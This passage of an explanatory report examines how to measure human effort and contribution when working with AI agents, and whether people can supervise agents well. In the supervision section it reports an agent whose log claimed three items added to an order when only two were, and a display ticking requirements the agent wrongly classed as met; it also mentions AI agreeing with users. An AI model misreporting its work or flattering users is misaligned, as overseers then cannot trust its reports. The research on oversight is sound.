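A developer with five sessions open would reproduce Anthropic's 80% figure without causing any delay that more attention would prevent. She could close three of the sessions and finish just as much. Agents would also wait if she went to lunch, and the percentage can't be used to tell these cases apart.

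Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little because, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, Claude Code charges for the text a model processes, not for time. Idle time is a problem mainly when somebody needs the result sooner.

Anthropic tripled its staff in a year, which should have added much more human attention. But the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while juniors remained about a quarter of hires in other departments. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hochstein's explanation is that companies think agents can do the well-defined tasks juniors usually get, but can't yet replace senior engineers' judgment. If he is right,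 Anthropic is short of people who can judge an agent's work, and hiring people without that skill would not help much.

### How long it would take to read everything

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. The calculation starts from tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models read and write:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute ÷ 60

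An employee whose agents produce 240,000 tokens in a week would have 180,000 words to read, which would take 720 minutes, or 12 hours. Hochstein gives the estimates for four groups of departments, and the word counts follow from the formula:

| Department | Weekly reading time per person | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 180,000 |
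| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

An engineer would need 424 hours to read one week's output, and a week has only 168. Reading for 40 hours would cover less than a tenth of the text. Both assumptions suit English prose better than code, which most people read more slowly, so the true reading time may be longer. At any plausible reading speed, an engineer could not read the whole output in a week.

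Engineers at Anthropic therefore can't be reading everything their agents write. A company with similar figures could not keep a promise to its customers that a person checks every step. Its staff would have to choose what to read and rely on tests, summaries and other agents for the rest. People with too much to check may also miss errors in what they do read.

People can review an agent's finished work without reading everything it writes, since its output also includes commands, progress notes and drafts that it later replaces. Suppose an agent writes 60,000 words while producing a 200-line change. Reading all of it would take four hours, but a colleague might review the 200 lines properly in twenty minutes.

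The comparison doesn't hold when the agent's steps have effects of their own. If an agent deletes a file or emails a customer, the final 200 lines may not show it. A reviewer then needs a record of those actions, though she can still skip most of the text around them. A more useful estimate would cover only the text that somebody uses and the actions that are hard to undo.

### Time spent managing agents

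Employees at Anthropic have built tools to deal with the volume, such as an agent that sorts requests from other agents by urgency and a performance review for agents. This meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. According to Dominguez, the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

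These percentages come from an automatic classifier that read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. It counted a chat as meta-work if the employee was writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing for other agents, building ways to monitor them, or documenting how to work with them. A rise from 10% to 22% in a sample of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but a one-line summary gives the classifier little information. A session in which someone plans a new feature for an agent to build could easily be classified either way.

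The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much of the working week people spend managing agents. An hour spent checking an agent's code might involve no meta-work session. Meta-work can also be quick for the person, because an agent does much of it too.

Some of the coordination happens away from the computer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which people have to discuss with one another.

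### Why an agent hour is not a human hour

A person has a limited number of hours to work, but agent hours increase whenever someone starts more agents, even if those agents repeat each other's work or fail. Agent hours also fall when a model gets faster.

Anthropic's output figures show how loosely hours and results are connected. Since December 2025, code commits per engineer had risen 5.1-fold, database queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee each 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The company's sales were growing rapidly anyway, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents. They compared 192 engineers before and after the first month in which each used an agent at least five times, with 74 engineers who hadn't adopted agents as a comparison group. Code output rose sharply after adoption. Engineers also deleted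 or reverted agents' code no more often than code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. But engineers choose when to adopt an agent, and some may do so just as they start a project that needs a lot of code.

An invented example shows how the alternatives to agent hours compare. An engineer asks an agent to update the software her company uses to take payments. The agent works for an hour, during which three subagents work for 40 minutes each. She spends 12 minutes planning, 8 minutes answering two questions and 20 minutes reviewing the result. The job would have taken her six hours by hand. The AI costs $15, and her time costs $75 an hour.

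| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent hours | 3 |
| Her time share | 40 minutes of 3 hours 40 minutes, or 18% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 6 |
| Her share of the cost | $50 of $65, or 77% |
| Human minutes per finished task | 40 |

Human-equivalent hours are the time a person would have needed without AI, so they don't change when the model gets faster or starts more subagents. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* uses this measure because a count of tasks gives a five-minute report the same weight as a five-day one. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies it to records of coding sessions. One model shortens the record while keeping the code changes, and a second estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful results. The estimate leaves out work the user rejected and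 time spent setting up subagents, but it counts a failure as a success if the user didn't notice it.

The work of people and agents can at least be compared in dollars. According to Anthropic, companies pay an average of about $13 for each day that a developer uses Claude Code. If the developer costs $75 an hour, their eight-hour day costs $600, or about 98% of the combined cost. By comparison, people account for 14% of the hours at Anthropic. The two figures describe different groups, and Anthropic's staff probably use far more AI than its customers do, but most of the difference comes from how cheap an agent hour is. If agents became cheaper, the human share of the cost would rise even if nobody worked differently.

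Human minutes per finished task is the easiest of these measures to act on, because it counts only human time, which is the scarce resource, and excludes unfinished work. It works for similar tasks, such as invoices or routine bug fixes, but the average would mean little for a team whose tasks range from fixing a typo to building a new product.

### A ratio for one task

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, combines human-equivalent hours with the time a person puts in. He calls the result leverage:

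leverage = human work displaced ÷ (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time)

For the payment software, that is 360 minutes ÷ (12 + 8 + 20), or 9, so the engineer displaces nine hours of work for every hour she spends. The formula leaves out the agent's running time, although that affects how many tasks she can have in progress at once.

Under this formula, a better model can raise leverage by displacing more work, and better planning or clearer reports can raise it by reducing the person's time. Loosmore also argues that every task requires a certain amount of information, and that the person can choose only when to supply it. If the engineer plans for 2 minutes instead of 12, the agent may ask five questions instead of two and the review may take 35 minutes, which would raise her total to 57 minutes and lower her leverage to 6.3. Loosmore expects information to take more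 of the person's time when it is supplied later, but he offers no measurements and lists the relative time required at each stage as an open question.

Loosmore thinks interruptions and review could eventually shrink to nothing, as agents remember more about a person's work and check one another, but that planning can't, because each task contains something new. If the payment task contains 3,600 bits of new information, the engineer would need three minutes to convey it at 20 bits a second, which he takes as the rough limit of speech. Her leverage could then never exceed 360 ÷ 3, or 120. The assumption about review is the weak point. Automated checks may greatly reduce the need for review, but someone still has to decide whether the checks are good enough.

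Leverage for a single task leaves out meta-work. Loosmore therefore gives a second version, which divides all the work displaced over a period by all the hours the person worked in it. Suppose the engineer delegates ten similar tasks in a week and also spends 3 hours 20 minutes writing standing instructions. She displaces 60 hours of work in 10 hours, so her leverage falls from 9 to 6. If the instructions then halve her time on each task, her leverage on another ten tasks the following week is 18. Over both weeks her leverage is 9, because the instructions have saved as much time as they took to write.

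The work displaced is the hardest quantity to measure because it never happened. Estimates tend to be too high when an agent's output looks right but contains subtle mistakes. The formula also assumes that every task succeeds. If a quarter of the engineer's tasks fail and she has to do them by hand, her leverage is 6.75 instead of 9. For work that nobody would have done without AI, such as the Bun rewrite, it isn't clear that the agent displaced anything.

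### When it pays to leave some of the work to people

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how much of a task a company should automate. They treat a task as a set of classification decisions, each with a required accuracy, where AI resolves some of the uncertainty and people resolve the rest. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely answers and 1 bit for two. If AI narrows eight answers to two, the person has a third of the uncertainty left to resolve and, in the simplest case, needs a third of the time.

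A simplified version of the model has two formulas:

human hours = hours without AI × share of the accuracy gap that AI leaves

total cost = cost of AI + hourly wage × human hours

Accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches the required level, because each further improvement takes disproportionately more data and computing. Suppose a factory spends 1,000 hours a year inspecting parts, at $40 an hour. With invented prices for the AI, its options are:

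| Share of the gap left to people | Cost of AI | Cost of labour | Total | Total if 100 factories share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $20,020 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $8,060 |
| 10% | $12,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $4,120 |
| 0% | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $600 |

A single factory does best when it leaves 20% of the gap to its inspectors. Full automation would cost it more than using no AI. If 100 factories share the system, full automation becomes by far the cheapest option.

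Li and colleagues applied their full model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work must be. They found that companies acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of what they pay for such tasks, mostly through partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That is plausible for specialised systems that one company has to train for itself, but less certain for general-purpose agents, because millions of customers share their development costs. The researchers themselves find that a system shared across the economy would usually leave people only a small part of the tasks it takes on.

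The model's assumption about checking is also optimistic, because human time falls in proportion to the remaining gap only when people know where the errors are. If AI classifies 900 of 1,000 parts correctly but can't indicate which 100 are wrong, an inspector must check all 1,000 to find them.

### What office workers report

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) covers a much wider group than Anthropic's staff. Glean sells AI software to companies. From December 2025 to January 2026, its research institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia. Workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", Glean's term for the work of making AI usable.

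According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, the workers surveyed spend roughly 17 hours a week on AI, of which 6.4 go on "botsitting". They spend 2.3 of those hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging mistakes. Headlines about the survey can give the impression that all 6.4 hours are spent checking AI, but giving context is closer to planning. Supervising and debugging take 3.9 hours, or somewhat under a quarter of the time spent on AI. Workers spend about as much time producing work with AI as they do botsitting, and the rest goes on learning the tools and building agents.

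The same workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean argues that botsitting uses up more than half of that, which would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours. But the workers may have already allowed for time spent correcting AI in their estimates, in which case subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting would count that time twice. Glean also has a commercial reason to emphasise missing context, because its product connects AI to a company's information.

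Glean's average saving of eleven hours a week is probably too high for most people who use AI at work. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Among those with jobs, 45% used AI for work at least once a month and 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, so only about a fifth of the users reported a saving near Glean's average. Many of the others have jobs with less computer work than Glean's respondents, which explains some of the difference. But that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, so an average is a poor measure of what a typical user saves.

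## How much does the person add to the result?

Estimates of hours saved compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they measure what AI adds to a person's work. Measuring what the person adds to the AI's work requires knowing how well the AI does alone. Few workplaces have that figure, but researchers have recorded it in well over a hundred experiments. In most of these, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone.

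### Three differences between three scores

The full comparison needs a score for the person alone, one for the AI alone and one for both together. Three measures follow from them:

- augmentation = together − person alone
- synergy = together − the better of the two alone
- the person's marginal contribution = together − AI alone

In the earlier example of the analyst's report, she scores 60 alone, the agent scores 80 alone, and together they score 90. Augmentation is therefore 30, and synergy and her marginal contribution are both 10. Synergy equals her marginal contribution only because the agent scores higher alone than she does. If she scored 80 alone and the agent 60, synergy would still be 10, but her marginal contribution would be 30.

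The analyst can use augmentation to decide whether to work with the agent. An employer who already has the agent can use the analyst's marginal contribution to judge whether involving her improves the report, and synergy to judge whether combining the two works better than choosing one.

None of these divides the 90 points between them. One method that does is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It considers every order in which the parties could have joined the work, and averages what each adds on joining:

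| Who starts | The analyst adds | The agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 60 | 30 |
| The agent | 10 | 80 |
| Average | 35 | 55 |

The two averages sum to 90, so the analyst gets credit for 35 points and the agent for 55.

Suppose the joint report had scored 76, perhaps because she cut a section that readers needed. Her marginal contribution would then be 76 − 80, or −4. Her Shapley value would still be (60 − 4) ÷ 2, or 28, because it averages her marginal contribution with the 60 points she would have scored alone. It would become negative only if the joint score fell below 20.

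The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit among people or systems that have already worked together, and it gives credit for ability that the job didn't need. That may be a fair way to divide a bonus, but it is a bad way to decide who should work on the next report, since an employer who kept the analyst on the task because of the 28 points would get a worse report. The split also depends on what the score would be if neither did anything. The calculation above assumes zero, but if the company could reissue last year's report for a score of 40, the analyst's credit for the 90-point report would be 15 and the agent's 35.

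### What experiments found before generative AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured all three scores. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the AI was not generative.

The analysis compares results on different scales using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. If report scores usually varied by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 would be a 5-point difference. Augmentation averaged 0.64, a medium to large gain, and synergy averaged −0.23, a small loss.

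The average conceals a large difference that depends on who was better alone. Where the person was better, the combination beat both, with a synergy of 0.46. Where the AI was better, synergy was −0.54. Two tasks from one team of researchers, who used the same design and interface for both, illustrate the difference:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying pictures of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
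| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Augmentation | 14 points | 9 points |
| Synergy | −4 points | 9 points |
| Person's marginal contribution | −4 points | 17 points |

Augmentation was larger for the hotel reviews, even though people made the AI's results worse there. A company that measured only augmentation would have concluded that the hotel reviews were the greater success.

A person can lower the score by overruling the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI judges 100 reviews and gets 73 right. If someone overrules it on 20 reviews, correcting 8 mistakes and spoiling 12 correct answers, the total falls to 69. With only two possible answers, overruling raises the score only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their data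 fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creation was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Synergy may be higher for creative work because it often combines an idea, which the person can supply, with a lot of routine production, which AI can do.

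Like many studies of "human-AI collaboration" from those years, these experiments were mainly about advice, and in over 95% of the arrangements the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The test for synergy is rather strict because it picks the better party after the scores are known. Luck in either solo score raises the standard, and an employer often can't tell beforehand which party would do better.

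### The same pattern with generative AI

The same three researchers have since automated their analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. A model from a different company rechecked the extracted figures for 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes.

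| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 figure for synergy shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results, so it is weak evidence that combining people and AI has become less effective. It is better evidence that the arrival of generative AI didn't turn the loss into a gain.

Of the 451 experiments behind the augmentation figure, only 54 also tested the AI alone. The rest, nearly nine in ten, can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done. The augmentation figure may also be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

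Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work rather than having both do the whole task, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as an idea to test.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues on diagnostic reasoning in medicine. Doctors without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%, and doctors with it 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Augmentation was therefore about 2 points, and the doctors' marginal contribution, measured against GPT-4 alone, was about minus 16. The doctors' low score with GPT-4 may reflect how they used the model as much as their medical judgment, since someone who asks an AI a narrow question doesn't get the full answer it could have given.

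*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested whether combining human and AI judgments could help people oversee advanced AI. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two would correct just 89 of the AI's mistakes in 1,000 items. Simply combining the judgments corrected a net 4, less than a twentieth of that maximum, because nothing indicated when to believe the person over the AI.

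### Field experiments with professionals and agents

Much office work has no single right answer, unlike diagnoses and bird pictures. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day in mid-2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had a commercial specialist and a research specialist. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

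The gains in quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI, were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 when nobody had AI, but by only 0.02 when everyone did. This suggests that AI largely replaced what a colleague adds to an average proposal. For a company that wants one excellent product, however, the best proposals matter more than the average. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The second person may therefore have added much more to the best proposals than to the typical one, although the difference between pairs and individuals with AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

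The experiment also measured how well people chose among ideas, separately from how well they came up with them. Participants drafted five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37%, while a random choice would be right 20% of the time. People with AI still produced better proposals because their five ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that people with AI chose less well because AI tends to agree with its users, or because they had a weaker grasp of ideas they hadn't fully worked out themselves.

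Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals, so AI's output share was often high. The experiment can show that AI helped the professionals, but the professionals' marginal contribution is unknown because there was no comparison group of proposals written by AI alone.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested a setup closer to the way people work with agents. In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Much like a human partner, the agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only people could submit an ad.

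People working with an agent each produced 50% more ads than people working with another person. Two people together still made about four ads for every three made by a person and an agent, so the agent replaced only part of a second person's output, but without a second wage. Raters scored the text of the human-agent ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-agent ads were also more similar to one another.

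The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. Ads with better text tended to get slightly more clicks and longer reading, but the difference in text quality between the two kinds of team was too small to give the human-agent ads a clear lead.

In the human-agent teams, people who left more of the writing to the agent produced better text but submitted fewer and less varied ads. They chose how much to delegate, so these differences may reflect what kind of worker delegates. Ju and Aral acknowledge that neither people nor the agent worked alone in the experiment. The results therefore compare two kinds of partner and can't be used to calculate any of the three measures.

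Both field experiments used models that were more than two years old by late 2026. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, and the person's marginal contribution would then shrink unless the joint score rose by as much. In the usage records, experts succeed more often than novices with Claude Code, which suggests that it matters who supervises. But every one of those sessions had a user, so there are no AI-only results to compare them with.

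### Does an agent involve the person at the right time?

In most of these experiments, people decided when to rely on AI. An agent that runs for an hour instead decides when to involve the person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this second decision in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a maze where they knew exactly how much the person could contribute.

An agent and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the game ended when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the agent decided which. It could move its own figure or give the person the turn, with or without suggesting a direction. In some games the agent's figure was five steps from the target and the person's was seven. In others the distances were equal, or the person's figure was closer. Using the person's figure saved two turns when it was closer and none otherwise.

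Three of the four models could solve almost every maze alone. They rarely gave the person the first move when the person had no advantage, but did so in about 80% of games when the person was closer. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It gave the person the first move in 42.5% of games when the person was closer and in 55% when the distances were equal, so how often it did this had little to do with whether the person's help was useful.

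Command R involved the person more often than the other models when there was no reason to, and less often when there was, so simply counting how often an agent consults people would have been misleading. An agent that seldom asks may be dividing the work well, while frequent requests may be a sign that it is weak at the task.

The stronger models let the person move, but no model ever gave up the first move without recommending a direction. Recommending one made sense in this game because the agent saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the part around their own figure. The person's advantage came from position rather than knowledge. It is still unclear whether agents would also yield to someone who knows something they don't, such as why a company needs its old invoices. The study was also small, with 480 games and four of its own researchers as the human players.

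### What the comparison leaves out

An AI working "alone" usually still depends on people. In an experiment, the researchers choose the task, write the instructions and decide what counts as a good answer. At work, somebody has to do the same. If the agent's solo score of 80 depends on a brief the analyst wrote, the comparison counts part of her work as the agent's. Without the brief, the agent might produce an excellent report on the wrong competitors. Her marginal contribution is 10 points if measured after the brief is finished, but it could be far more if measured from the point when someone has to decide what the company needs to know.

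The scores also leave out the time and money spent. A gain of ten points may not justify an hour and a half of the analyst's time on a routine report, but could easily justify it on one that guides a takeover. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate agents for companies, therefore reports how reliable a particular combination of people and AI is, how much oversight it needs, and what it costs to run.

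Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Consent can rule it out too, as when a patient has agreed to an operation on the understanding that a surgeon would decide whether to go ahead. If a program would make the right decision slightly more often, the hospital has a reason to ask patients whether they would accept it, but not to make the change without telling them.

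A single comparison can't capture learning either, and the 2026 analysis doesn't cover skills over the long term. The junior lawyers who review AI's first drafts to develop their judgment may add nothing to this year's drafts but a good deal to later ones. Skills can also decline, which can make the agent appear more helpful even if the joint result hasn't improved. Suppose that after relying on her agent for a year, the analyst would score only 50 alone. If their joint score is still 90, augmentation has risen from 30 to 40 only because she has become worse at the job.

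Short experiments are likely to miss errors that are rare but expensive. Suppose an agent makes payments for a company, and having a person check them costs $2 per payment in time and needless delays. One payment in 1,000 would send $10,000 to a fraudster. If she catches every such payment, she saves an average of $10 for each payment she checks, a net gain of $8. But a trial with 100 payments has about a 90% chance of including no fraud, in which case her measured contribution would be minus $2 per payment. The true figure depends on how reliably she notices fraud after hundreds of harmless payments, and she has to catch more than one case in five for the checking to save more than it costs.

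## Can people supervise AI agents well?

Hiring someone to check an agent's payments makes sense only if she notices the fraudulent ones. To supervise well, she needs to know what the agent did, and she needs the skill to judge whether it was right, the time to do so, and the power to stop the agent. In recent experiments, people with all the time and control they needed still missed about half of the errors that no test or alarm had flagged, yet they were usually confident in their decisions.

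### The ironies of automation

This problem is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who run automated chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

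An operator who monitors an automated plant has to take over when something goes wrong, so she gets the hardest cases and loses the practice that would prepare her for them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Because skills fade without use, a once-skilled operator may perform like a beginner after a long period of monitoring. She may also have lost track of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running.

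Checking the machine's decisions is difficult too, because companies install computers to decide faster and more accurately than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Companies that no longer hire junior analysts may face the same problem.

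Supervising a coding agent is easier than supervising an autopilot in one respect, because a developer can usually stop the agent and spend an hour reading the code, while a pilot has to keep the plane in the air. But developers can lose practice, just as operators of automated systems do.

### Vigilance and automation bias

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half-hours. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim goes further than these figures support, since people still noticed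 nearly three-quarters of the double jumps, but missing one in four would be unacceptable for many kinds of safety check.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simplified flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although they knew their other instruments were reliable.

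Someone who approves an agent's actions all day sees few harmful requests, and the agent's good record gives her a reason to trust the next request. Researchers can't tell from approval rates how often this leads to a mistake, so they have to test people on work containing errors the researchers already know about.

### Knowing what the agent did

Agents usually provide a record of their steps, but it can be long and is sometimes wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to an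 online food order, and a participant believed it although the agent had added only two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. Twelve other people judged finished tasks with the old display and the new one. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display helped them find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

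Part of the reason may be that the new display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had classed as met, even if it wasn't. In an earlier round of the research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clear account of sensible steps can therefore make a wrong result more convincing. The studies were small, but they give little support to the idea that better explanations from agents would be enough for people to supervise them well.

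### Judging whether the result is right

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice mistakes in an agent's code. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

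Participants readily noticed the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks passed, they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
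| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways, such as reading the code directly. Very few people skipped checking. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A participant could find this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but she first had to realise that refunds might be a problem.

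More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The finding on programming skill fits with Claude Code sessions, where users who know the subject of a task tend to succeed more often.

People could also review a short statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for example that a list is in alphabetical order. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident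 in both cases.

A review with those two rates would be much less useful than it sounds. Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 assertions, of which 100 are wrong. She accepts 666 of the 900 correct ones and 51 of the wrong ones. Of the 717 she accepts, 7% are wrong, compared with 10% before the review. She also rejects 234 correct assertions, nearly five for every wrong one she catches.

Comments that explained the assertions in plain English didn't help overall. People made worse judgments with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with accurate ones, and the flawed comments made them more confident than having no comment.

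Experiments with planted errors may underestimate how well people catch errors at work. Some participants in the coding study said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and none of them knew the code as well as a developer knows her own project. But they had to check only one function at a time, while an agent can change hundreds of files. The share of errors caught also depended heavily on the error, ranging from 8% to 75% across the coding tasks. An employer would therefore have to measure how many of an agent's mistakes its own staff catch, rather than assume they catch half.

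### Time and the power to stop

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to fixing the defect rather than to checking. They also spent 62% of the time without typing in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judges supervisors by how active they look could discourage them from stopping to read and think.

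At work, people have much more to check and less time to check it. Engineers at Anthropic could read only a small fraction of what their agents wrote. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before the experiment, and one said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

The power to stop an agent is usually easier to provide, because most coding tools let the user interrupt at any time. But stopping is useful only if it leaves the work in a safe state. Bainbridge pointed out that some processes can be shut down cheaply, while others, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be kept stable. Interrupting an agent that is drafting a report does no harm, but stopping one halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database could leave some records in neither database, unless someone has kept the old one intact.

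A supervisor who has a stop button may also be reluctant to press it. If her manager counts finished tasks, each interruption makes her look less productive. Her power to stop an agent in practice therefore depends on her employer as well as on the software.

### Does using AI weaken the skills that supervision needs?

If people learn to judge work by doing it, leaving the work to agents could make them worse supervisors. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three more problems, these participants got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked without AI throughout.

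The way the researchers excluded people who couldn't do fractions probably inflated the gap. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach that number by copying answers. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, while those who had asked for hints got 76%.

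These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers. They show that people can do worse, and may try less hard, immediately after losing AI help, but not that they lose a skill permanently.

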